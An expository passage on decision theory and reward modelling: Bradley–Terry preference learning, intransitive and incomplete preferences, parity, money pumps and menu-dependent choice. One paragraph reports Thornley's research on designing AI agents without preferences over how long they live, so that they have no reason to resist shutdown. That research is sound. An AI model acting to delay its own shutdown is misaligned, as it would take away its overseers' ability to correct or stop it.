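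Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay for each improvement. They collected over 25,000 answers from five annotators, who reported that this took about 6–10% longer than choosing a response. To test the method, they asked annotators to choose between whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training with the payment amounts picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training with choices alone. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases.

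In a more realistic test, both methods produced the annotators' preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to the responses that annotators said they would pay more for, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The method that used only choices did better on style. These results suggest that stated amounts contain information about the strength of preferences. But the annotators never paid anything, and the method assumes that £5 always represents five times as much value as £1.

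Many developers already collect some information about the strength of preferences. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. Almost everyone then reduces these grades to which response won. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that discarding the grades can make a ranking more accurate if one ranks items by adding up their results. But this result is about recovering the order of the items, and the grades could still help in estimating how strongly people prefer one item to another.

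The scores can also depend on which pairs the annotators see. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if no scores fit exactly, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Suppose people make each of the three choices in the dessert cycle 73% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the desserts get equal scores, as before. If nobody compares mousse with maple pie, maple pie gets the highest score and mousse the lowest.

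In simulations with about 131,000 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct and 6.6 points when it was wrong. More data could not remove all of the error when the model was wrong.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested them all on responses from one, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82.2% of pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP, whose comparisons were the best connected to the test responses, scored 78.4%. The other two datasets focus on safety and were less well connected, and their models scored 74.0% and 74.8%. Connection doesn't fully explain the scores, because the model trained on the worst-connected dataset did slightly better than the one trained on the next worst. The correct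 answers came from another reward model, not from people. And since the test checks only the order of two responses, a high score is no evidence that the differences between rewards are the right size.

### Whether a single score fits

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between annotators as error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) found that most disagreements came from factors such as unclear tasks or different tastes in style. Suppose half the annotators strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones. Each kind of answer wins 50% of the time, so the model gives them equal scores, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

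Pairwise comparisons may not even be enough to identify the groups that annotators fall into. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that this requires rankings of at least three responses. To see why, suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each response beats each of the others half the time. The same is true in a second population where half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, even though everyone in the first population puts B in the middle and everyone in the second puts A there. We could tell the populations apart if we knew which annotator had made each choice and each had judged all three pairs.

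Pooling the answers of people who each have consistent preferences can also produce cycles, just as combining Mr Jones's three consistent rankings of the properties did. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether something similar happens within a single language model. They asked seven models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, and repeated each comparison with different wordings and in both orders. The tasks were to judge which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

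If a single score with independent errors explains the choices, then whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would explain. For example, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

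Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings, which often predicted the choices better. Fitting the human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas took the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings. These answers came from many people, so they don't show that any one person has more than one ranking. The mixture also doesn't fully explain the language models' violations, because it used essentially one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, while almost all the combinations had violations.

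In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give each response an ordinary score and add a second component that can represent cycles, much as HodgeRank separates the two. This improved results by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, when they used a small Google model, Gemma-2B-it. They assume that human preferences contain cycles but don't measure how common those cycles are. The small gain suggests that a single score already captures most of what this test measures.

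*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each of several ratings. In principle, such a model could distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the annotators love and half hate, even if both have the same average rating.

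## The view that some outcomes cannot be ranked

Annotators who compare responses for a reward model have to pick one, even if they have no preference. Some philosophers and economists think that people often have no preference between two outcomes, and that asking more questions wouldn't reveal one. If this view is right, an accurate account of a person's preferences leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

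### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. Suppose that music would pay £30,000 a year and law £50,000. The argument goes as follows.

1. Law at £50,000 is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law at £51,000 is better than law at £50,000.
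3. Law at £51,000 is not better than music.
4. If law at £50,000 and music were equally good, law at £51,000 would be better than music, which contradicts step 3.
5. So law at £50,000 is not better than music, worse than it, or equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to the 1950s, when Duncan Luce published it and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who invented the example of Mr Jones and his three properties. Step 4 relies only on transitivity. Steps 1 and 3 are judgements about the case, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain why so many people share them.

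Such cases can arise in minor choices. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes someone who has no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who prefers mint with the chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, which need different numbers. A large enough change to either option would create a preference. If someone put raisins in the mint, for example, this person would choose the pistachio.

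### Four explanations

Not knowing which career is better could explain why £1,000 makes no difference to the person, but it doesn't have to produce a gap in their preferences. Someone who thinks either career might turn out better by the equivalent of £20,000 a year learns little from a small raise about which is better. But if they weighed the possibilities by their probabilities, as expected utility requires, they would usually prefer one career. If the two came out exactly equal, the raise would make them prefer the career that offered it.

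A second explanation is that "better" is vague. Some people are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for others there is no fact of the matter, even if we count every hair. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that law is better than music. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument can't distinguish this situation from one in which law is definitely neither better than music, worse than it, nor equally good. Everyone accepts that some words are vague, so this explanation adds nothing to our picture of value. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out true gaps, but he relies on a principle about comparisons to which several philosophers have found counterexamples.

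Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. Working back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

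Chang's argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies in the same way on the vagueness of "comparable with". If he is right, the series of sculptors gives us no reason to believe in parity.

The last explanation is that the careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. Chang thinks that we then couldn't make a justified choice. Amartya Sen requires only that the option we choose not be worse than another, so we could choose either career.

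These differences matter for building a utility function. If the person does not know which career is better, there is a ranking to discover. If "better" is vague, there are many acceptable ways to complete the ranking, and none is definitely right. If the careers are on a par or incomparable, every complete ranking includes a false claim about them.

All four explanations concern which career is better, whereas Armstrong wants to know what someone prefers. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On this definition, the careers could be on a par even though a particular person strongly prefers music, and a complete account of that person's preferences would still be accurate. The small-improvement argument therefore counts against a complete utility function only if the person has no preference between the careers.

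In an example from Raz, the lack of a ranking seems to be part of what the person values. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to rank companionship against money is a condition of being capable of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it implies that anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. A utility function would misdescribe the person who refuses to rank the two, because it would put a price on the month, however high. Chang objects that whether two things can be compared would then depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The indignation also may not show that a ranking is missing, since people can find an offer insulting even when they know exactly how they would rank its outcomes.

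A sense of loss also isn't good evidence that two options can't be ranked. James Griffin points out that people may regret what they give up even when they know which option is better. For example, someone who clearly prefers vanilla may still feel that two scoops of vanilla don't replace one scoop of chocolate.

### Several utility functions instead of one

If one utility function can't represent a person with gaps, several may. Robert Aumann dropped completeness from utility theory in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed the approach in 2004. In the version set out by Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, a set of utility functions represents a person if

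x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set.

Suppose the person choosing a career loves music, but can say only that working in it is worth between £10,000 and £30,000 a year to them. We can represent their preferences with two utility functions, both measured in thousands of pounds. Each adds a bonus for music to the salary, which is 10 in one function and 30 in the other.

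| Offer | Utility with a bonus of 10 | Utility with a bonus of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Music at £30,000 | 40 | 60 |
| Law at £39,000 | 39 | 39 |
| Law at £50,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Law at £51,000 | 51 | 51 |
| Law at £61,000 | 61 | 61 |

Both functions put law at £51,000 above law at £50,000. They disagree about whether each of these law jobs is better than music, so both pairs are gaps, as the small-improvement argument requires. Both rank law at £61,000 above music and law at £39,000 below it. The person can therefore rank the music job against any law job, except when the law salary is between £40,000 and £60,000. Adding a third function with a bonus of 20 would change nothing, because whenever the first two agree, the third agrees with them.

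Schmeidler's continuity conditions rule out this natural kind of gap. As with the pupils' marks, a tiny change can remove a strict preference. Law at exactly £60,000 is strictly better than music, but at a penny less the two are unranked.

A set of utility functions can also represent preferences over lotteries, with each function assigning a lottery the average utility of its prizes. The main theorem, which Danan states, is that with finitely many possible prizes, a closed, bounded set of utility functions that includes all mixtures of its members can represent someone's preferences over lotteries exactly when those preferences are reflexive, transitive, continuous and independent. These are essentially von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions without completeness. With infinitely many prizes, the same conditions may not be enough.

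Armstrong's synthesis would produce a single function. If that function gave music a bonus of 20, it would rank law above music at any salary above £50,000. That is a sensible compromise, but nobody could tell from it that the person was sure about a salary of £61,000 and had no view about £51,000. An AI that kept the whole set of functions could act on the person's preference at £61,000 and ask them about £51,000.

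### Gambles between unranked outcomes

Gaps in a person's preferences cause a puzzle when a choice involves risk. Suppose a fair coin will decide the person's career, and they can choose between two gambles.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Law at £50,000 | Music at £30,000 |
| Sweetened | Music at £30,001 | Law at £50,001 |

The sweetened gamble gives the same chance of each career, with an extra pound, which seems a good reason to choose it. But however the coin lands, the person will have no preference between the two gambles' results. They know this in advance, so it is unclear why they should prefer the sweetened gamble now.

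In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that the person should take the extra pound. They use a simpler bet to answer one defence of the opposite view, which is that we may always share the attitudes of our fully informed selves. One gamble pays £51,000 in law on heads and £50,000 on tails, and another pays the reverse. The person knows they won't be indifferent between the two results once the coin has landed. Yet they should clearly be indifferent between the gambles before the toss, so we can't always defer to our informed selves.

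Francis and Gustafsson then look at the considerations behind the gap. The chance of a fulfilling career is the same in both of the original gambles, and the sweetened one pays more on average. No consideration favors the other gamble. Both utility functions in the set also rank the sweetened gamble higher, by the value of a pound.

In another of their examples, someone chooses between a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. They might be unable to rank the first package against either of the others, and still prefer it to the coin toss, which offers only $150,000 and 30 days on average. If we only asked them to compare the packages themselves, we would learn that they can't rank the first against the other two, but not that they prefer it to the coin toss. To predict that preference, we would have to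 know how they value pay and holiday separately.

### Easy choices and hard ones

People who cannot rank some outcomes still choose between them, and their choices can look inconsistent. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes such a person with two relations. One contains the rankings the person finds easy, such as $10 over $5. It is a preorder, so it may leave some pairs unranked. The other records the person's observed choices from pairs. It is complete, because people do choose, but it may not be transitive.

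Two conditions connect a person's choices to their easy rankings. First, the choices must agree with every easy ranking. Second, if the person chooses x over y and easily ranks y at least as high as z, they must also be willing to choose x over z. The same holds if they easily rank x at least as high as y and choose y over z.

Suppose that on Monday our musician chooses law at £50,000 over music, and on Tuesday chooses music over law at £51,000. By the second condition, they must be willing to choose law at £51,000 over music, and music over law at £50,000. So they could choose either career at either salary, although they would never choose law at the lower salary over law at the higher one. Their choices violate transitivity, but only in comparisons that involve the hard choice between law and music.

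Nishimura and Ok prove that a set of preorders can represent any such pair of relations. A ranking is easy if every preorder in the set agrees on it, and a choice is one that at least one preorder supports. With more than two options, they assume that the person first discards any option that another easily beats, then applies the second relation only to the rest.

This view explains cycles differently from Armstrong's energy rule, which treats each answer as a measurement of strength of preference. If some answers come from hard choices, they may not measure anything, but the rule would still fit numbers to them. An observer sees only the choices and can't directly tell which were hard. Nishimura and Ok show how to find the largest set of easy rankings that fits someone's choices, but this set describes the most decisive person compatible with the data, and the real person may be less decisive.

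Danan suggests a similar approach for a society whose members' preferences have gaps. He proves that no rule meeting some modest conditions, such as ranking two options equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, can combine these preferences into a complete ranking that satisfies independence for lotteries. So a society might first use a coherent ranking with gaps, and use a complete but less coherent one only where the first does not rank the options against each other.

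### Looking for gaps in behaviour

Researchers could use the small-improvement argument to test for a gap in someone's preferences. They would have the person choose between law and music many times, then raise the law salary slightly and repeat the choices. If the person still sometimes chooses each career, they may neither prefer one nor value the two equally.

But a person who values the careers equally and sometimes makes mistakes would behave in almost the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a raise worth 0.1 units of utility would increase their share of choices for law only from 50% to about 52.5%. To find a gap, we would have to show that the share didn't change systematically over a range of salaries, or let people decline to choose. Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random between two options. This suits his purpose of designing AI systems with a certain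 behaviour, but in humans every mistake would count as a gap.

Voters can decline to choose between candidates by leaving a race blank. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, studied the 2018 election in Lorain County, Ohio, where 116,231 people voted. In the six statewide races that listed the candidates' parties on the ballot, between about 1.5% and 5% of these voters left the race blank. In the two state Supreme Court races, which didn't list parties, 25% and 26% did.

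Beresteanu and Rigotti also used the order of the names on the ballot. Ohio rotates this order from one precinct to the next, so it should be unrelated to what a precinct's voters want. If every voter could rank the two candidates, and the order didn't affect that ranking, it couldn't affect the result. But in one race, they estimate that Donnelly won 67.5% of the votes when his name came first and 64.9% when it came second. In the other, they estimate that Stewart won 58.0% when his name came first and 54.7% when it came second.

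At most 64.9% of those who voted in the first race preferred Donnelly, since otherwise he would have won a larger share when listed second on the ballot. By the same reasoning, at most 32.5% preferred his opponent. That leaves at least 2.6% who preferred neither candidate, and at least 3.3% in the other race. If everyone who left a race blank was also unable to rank the candidates, which Beresteanu and Rigotti consider plausible, the figures rise to about 27% and 29% of all those who went to the polls.

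These numbers don't distinguish gaps from ties. Beresteanu and Rigotti follow the usual practice of assuming that exact indifference almost never happens, so a voter who thought the candidates equally good and ticked the first name would count as having a gap. The numbers also don't show that the gaps would remain if voters knew more. Far fewer people left a race blank when the ballot listed parties, which suggests that many who left the court races blank didn't know enough about the candidates. The effect of name order also varied a lot between counties, and in some it was negative.

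Their model gives each option an upper and a lower utility, and a voter prefers one option to another only if its lower utility exceeds the other's upper utility. This is cruder than using a set of utility functions. In the careers example, music at £30,000 would have a range from 40 to 60, and music at £31,000 a range from 41 to 61. The ranges overlap, so the model leaves the two options unranked, although anyone would take the extra £1,000. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that ranges of this kind can't represent parity.

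### Whether gaps lead to losses

The main objection to gaps is that they let a person end up with something worse through a series of swaps that are each acceptable to them. Suppose our musician has an offer of £51,000 in law. Someone proposes swapping it for the job in music, and the musician agrees, having no preference against it. Someone then proposes swapping the music job for law at £50,000, and the musician agrees for the same reason. The musician has now lost £1,000 a year and would even pay £500 to get the first offer back, after which the swaps could start again.

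Our musician could refuse at any point without going against a preference, whereas Mr Jones strictly preferred each swap of his properties. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, shows more generally that no series of offers can compel an agent to accept a sure loss if its preferences meet Suzumura's condition, even if it never looks ahead. The condition forbids cycles that contain a strict preference. Francis and Gustafsson also note that money-pump arguments against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

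Still, it would be better not to depend on luck. Some replies apply particularly to careers, since someone who keeps switching never succeeds in either one, and a person who has committed to music may come to value it more. Broome argues that choosing music over law at £51,000 also means choosing music over any worse job in law. People may change their minds later if they disown the earlier choice, but something is wrong if they endorse both at once.

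Under Petersen's general rule, an agent making a choice first sets aside any available plan that it likes strictly less than another. Among the rest, it avoids any plan that is worse than one available earlier. When the musician has given up law at £51,000 for music and is then offered law at £50,000, the new offer is acceptable on its own, but they refuse it because they could have had £51,000. The rule never requires them to act against a preference, because they only use earlier options to choose between plans they haven't ranked.

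Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and knows what choices lie ahead never ends up with one outcome when it could have had another that it strictly preferred. The result also holds when there are chance events, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A version in which the agent reasons backwards from the end doesn't need this condition.

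Some philosophers think it irrational for a preference between two options to depend on the past, as it seems to when the musician refuses law at £50,000 only because of an earlier offer. Thornley replies that, for artificial agents, it matters only that they can make a plan and stick to it. He wants to deliberately leave some preferences out of an AI. If it had no preference between a longer and a shorter life, however good or bad each was, it would have no reason to give anything up to delay its own shutdown. But he needs to be sure that it wouldn't form the missing preferences to protect itself from money pumps.

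### Acting as if there were no gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences make choices they would regret. In the discussion below Petersen's theorems, Wentworth replied that such an agent picks one of its acceptable plans at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. We may not know in advance which preferences these will be, but the gaps are gone once the agent begins to act. For example, a musician who turns down a £50,000 job in law looks exactly like someone who prefers music.

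Petersen answers that a choice between acceptable options doesn't reveal a preference. Offered all three jobs, the musician might take music today and law at £51,000 if the same choice came up again. A complete ranking could allow both choices only if these two jobs were tied. Music would then rank above law at £50,000, so the musician would always take music when offered just those two, but in fact the musician might take either.

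Petersen accepts that when unforeseen options appear, remembering past offers can fill some gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent may then have to refuse an option it would otherwise have been free to take. But he proves a limit to this. Suppose the options fall into classes, where the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent then always remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

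This suits Thornley's agents, which can rank lives of the same length but never lives of different lengths. It doesn't cover the musician, who can rank law at £61,000 against both music and law at £50,000 but can't rank those two against each other, so no such classes exist. For ordinary gaps in human preferences, which a large enough raise will close, Petersen offers only the weaker guarantee that the agent remains free to choose among options it can't rank against each other, if it prefers nothing else to any of them.

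Wentworth and Petersen didn't agree, partly because they were asking different questions. Wentworth wanted to predict what an agent will do, and he has a point when the agent faces a single known series of choices. Any plan that Petersen's rule allows leads to a result that some completion of the agent's preferences ranks highest, so an observer couldn't tell that those preferences had gaps. But the preferences don't determine which completion. An AI choosing a career path for the musician would have to act consistently, which it could do by picking one value for the bonus and keeping to it. It wouldn't have to conclude that the musician had always valued music at that amount, and it could let the musician choose the amount.

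## The view that comparing pairs misses part of what people value

A list of pairwise comparisons may miss part of what a person values, even if it leaves unranked every pair the person doesn't rank. Critics point to choices among three or more options, how people arrive at their comparisons, and the reasons behind them.

### Choosing from three or more options

If preferences over pairs fully capture what someone values, we should be able to use them to predict what that person will choose from any menu. They will be willing to take an option exactly when they prefer nothing else on the menu to it. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) calls such choices rationalizable and reports that they are the ones that satisfy two conditions Amartya Sen set out in 1971.

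- **α:** If the person would choose an option from a menu, they would also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- **γ:** If the person would choose an option from each of several menus, they would also choose it from all those menus put together.

If a person meets both conditions, their choices from pairs determine their choices from larger menus. For example, if a diner would choose the soup from a long menu, then by α they would also choose it from every pair on that menu that includes it. Conversely, if they would choose the soup over the fish and over the pie, then by γ they would choose it when all three are available.

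Sen later described a polite guest who would take an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one for somebody else. He breaks α because he refuses an apple that he would have chosen from the larger menu, yet nobody would call him confused. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

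People can also learn about an option from what else is on the menu. In an example by Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the only alternative is steak, but orders steak when the restaurant also serves frog's legs. The diner infers that a kitchen able to cook frog's legs can probably cook a good steak.

The guest and the diner have good reasons for their choices, but the *decoy effect* is harder to justify. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that people choosing between two products shift toward one of them when a third is added that is clearly worse than that one but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose a buyer is torn between a cheap camera and an expensive one that takes better pictures. Adding a third camera that costs more than the expensive one and takes slightly worse pictures than it should make the buyer more likely to choose the expensive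 one.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing this effect. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found it when numbers described every feature of a product, but generally not when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also failed to find it in most of their attempts. Huber and his colleagues replied that one shouldn't expect the effect if people already have strong preferences or don't notice which option is worse. The effect is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences about things they know well depend on which other options are available. It might still distort answers to short verbal questions about unfamiliar situations, such as Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals.

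### Describing the outcome more finely

The usual reply is that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two and leaving the other for somebody else. The guest prefers taking one of two to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. Armstrong's notion of an outcome already allows for this distinction.

The definition of a preference also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement that explains a person's choices, while many economists identify it with the choices or the disposition to make them. Armstrong shares the philosophers' view. If the guest judges it better to leave the last apple, that judgement stays the same even when his choices change with the menu.

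Finer descriptions create many more outcomes to compare, though. If an outcome includes the menu it came from, three options become nine outcomes, because each option appears on three different menus of two or more. Ten options become 5,110 outcomes. Most of the distinctions won't matter to anyone, but we can't tell from the comparisons in advance which ones do.

A more serious worry is that redescription can excuse any cycle of preferences. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man called Maurice who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from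 staying at home after turning down Rome, which removes the cycle. Anyone with cyclic preferences could say the same, including Mr Jones with his three properties. If we always accept this reply, the requirement that preferences be transitive rules nothing out.

Broome proposes that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is plausibly such a difference, so Maurice may be justified in treating his outcomes as different. Mr Jones is not, if the only difference he can cite is that a different property was on offer. This limit restores some content to transitivity, but applying it requires a view about which preferences are reasonable, which a list of preferences can't provide. Sen had reached much the same conclusion about choices.

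Armstrong could use a weaker rule and look at Maurice's mental model. If Maurice pictures himself as a coward only when he has turned down the mountains, his model already contains two ways of staying at home. This rule accepts whatever Maurice cares about, sensible or not, which suits a project that tries to record people's values as they are. It also explains why Armstrong needs judgements as well as choices. Maurice can never choose between his two ways of staying at home, since which one he gets depends on what he has refused, so one can only ask him which is worse.

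The same dispute arises over risk. People with Allais's preferences may feel that winning nothing is worse if they could have had £1 million for certain. If we treat winning nothing in that situation as a separate outcome, we can make their preferences fit expected utility theory. Richard Pettigrew argues that the theory can capture the preferences of people who are sensitive to risk in ways like this. Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, argues that it can't, but that such people are still rational.

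### What a third option can reveal

The guest violates α, but someone who is unsure about the facts may violate γ. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, which we can restate as a choice about the weather. One bet pays £100 if it rains tomorrow, another pays £100 if it stays dry, and the third option is £40 for certain. The person choosing has no exact probability for rain, but thinks it is between 25% and 75%. For simplicity, suppose that each extra pound is worth the same to them.

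The certain £40 is better than the bet on rain if the chance of rain is 30%, and worse if it is 70%. So the person can't rank those two options, and they can't rank the £40 against the bet on dry weather either. But whatever the chance of rain, one of the bets is worth at least £50 on average, so the £40 is never the best of the three options.

Someone who takes only options that are best on at least one of their probabilities will therefore accept the £40 when either bet is the only alternative, but refuse it when both bets are available. The philosopher Isaac Levi, one of Schervish's co-authors, proposed this rule, called *E-admissibility*. A cautious person might instead compare the worst cases and take the £40, because each bet could be worth as little as £25. Someone else might reject an option only if a single alternative is better on every probability, which leaves all three options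 acceptable. Both of these other rules compare options two at a time, so this argument against pairs depends on whether Levi's rule is right.

Defenders of pairs can also reply by adding the option of tossing a coin to decide between the two bets. This option is worth £50 on average, whatever the chance of rain, so it beats the £40 in a direct comparison. Peter Walley proved a general result. Suppose the menu includes every such mixture of its options, and the person's set of probabilities includes all its own mixtures and its boundary. Then any option that Levi's rule rejects would also be rejected in a comparison with just one other option.

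People's beliefs may not be so tidy. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane describe two medical experts who disagree about a patient. Treatment A works if the patient has no allergy, and treatment B if the patient has one. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. A third plan is to use A on a cloudy day and B on a sunny one, but checking the weather lowers its value by 0.01.

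The first expert thinks the chance of an allergy is 40% and the chance of sun is 20%. The second puts them at 60% and 80%. Both think the weather has nothing to do with the allergy. The table shows the average value of each plan according to each expert and an even blend of their opinions.

| Plan | First expert | Second expert | Even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
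| Treatment B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Decide by the weather | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

One hospital manager might consider only the experts' own opinions, while another also considers every blend of them. The two managers would agree about every pair of plans, because a blend averages the experts' values, so a plan that both experts value above another also has the higher value in every blend. But when all three plans are available, the first manager rules out deciding by the weather because neither expert thinks it best. The second manager keeps it because it ranks highest in the even blend.

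The managers disagree about whether it could make sense to pay for a weather report when choosing a medicine. The even blend links weather and allergies, with a 56% chance of an allergy on a sunny day and 50% overall, although neither expert believes in any link. This disagreement matters, but questions about pairs would never reveal it. Tossing a coin between A and B doesn't help either, since that is worth only 0.50.

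The same thing can happen with values. In the previous section, adding a third utility function didn't change how the musician ranked pairs of jobs, but it can change choices from larger menus. Suppose two musicians can each choose between a law job paying £50,000 and a music job paying £30,000. One values working in music at either £10,000 or £30,000 a year, and the other also accepts every figure in between. An orchestra now offers them a legal job at £42,000 that brings half the satisfaction of playing. If working in music is worth £10,000, the orchestra job is worth £47,000 in total, which is less than the law job. If it is worth £30,000, the orchestra job is worth £57,000 and the music job £60,000. The first musician therefore turns the orchestra job down. The second might take it, because if working in music is worth £20,000, the orchestra job is worth £52,000 and the other two are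 worth £50,000 each.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the right menus can always uncover such differences in belief, because for any probability there is a menu that tests whether a person takes it seriously. To test a 50% chance of rain, one can offer the person £50 for certain alongside the two £100 bets. All three options are worth the same if the chance of rain is exactly 50%, but otherwise one of the bets is worth more. So the person will accept the certain £50 only if 50% is among the probabilities they take seriously.

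Some of these differences are too fine to matter in practice. Schervish and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that differ by a single point on their boundary. Two people with these beliefs would choose alike from every pair of options, even with mixtures of options allowed, but differently from a particular menu of three. If one of the payoffs on that menu changes by any amount, they choose alike again.

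All this applies only to people with gaps in their preferences. Someone with one set of probabilities and one utility function ranks everything, so their ranking of pairs determines what they choose from any menu. Armstrong's claim that one can rebuild larger comparisons from pairs is correct for them but not for the musicians or the hospital managers. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) makes the general point that a choice function can express preferences that comparisons of pairs don't fully determine. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) offers a way to use this extra information. It starts with a finite record of the options a person has definitely rejected from various menus, and works out what they should reject from other menus. An AI could add such rejections to its list of pairs.

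### Cycles in the laboratory

Whether comparing pairs can produce a ranking depends on how often people's preferences form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The most famous evidence of such cycles comes from an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, ranging from an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00 to a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each step lowered the chance by 1 in 24 and raised the prize by 25 cents. He showed each chance as a shaded sector of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay.

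Tversky expected people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles had similar odds and the better chance of winning when the odds were far apart, so their preferences would form a cycle. From eighteen volunteers, he selected eight whose early answers leaned this way and had them choose between each pair twenty times. Most of the eight showed the pattern, though not every time, so he counted someone as having a cycle if they made each choice in it more than half the time.

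Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) argued that Tversky's test is the wrong one. Suppose someone's tastes fluctuate, so that they rank A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. Two-thirds of the time they will choose A over B, and they will choose B over C and C over A just as often. By Tversky's test these choices form a cycle, although the person's ranking is transitive at every moment.

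A better test uses the fact that any one ranking can agree with at most two of these three choices. If a person always has some ranking, the three percentages can add up to at most 200%. In the dessert cycle from earlier, where people made each choice 73% of the time, they add up to 219%, so no mixture of rankings could produce them. Regenwetter and his colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and found that much of the evidence was compatible with transitive preferences. Michael Birnbaum replied that their method assumes a person's repeated answers are independent, and that real cycles in how someone answers several questions together may not show up in the percentages for separate pairs.

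If Regenwetter and his colleagues are right, cycles are rarer than people thought, which supports Armstrong's case. But they preserve transitivity by assuming that each person switches between several rankings. As with the annotators who disagree about three responses, different mixtures of rankings can produce the same percentages for every pair. A utility function fitted to those percentages would then describe an average of the person's rankings, which may not match any of them.

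### Questions that shape their own answers

People's answers also depend on how they are asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between bets like these and to price each one. One gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with real money in 1979, hoping to show that it had been badly designed, but they found the same *preference reversal*.

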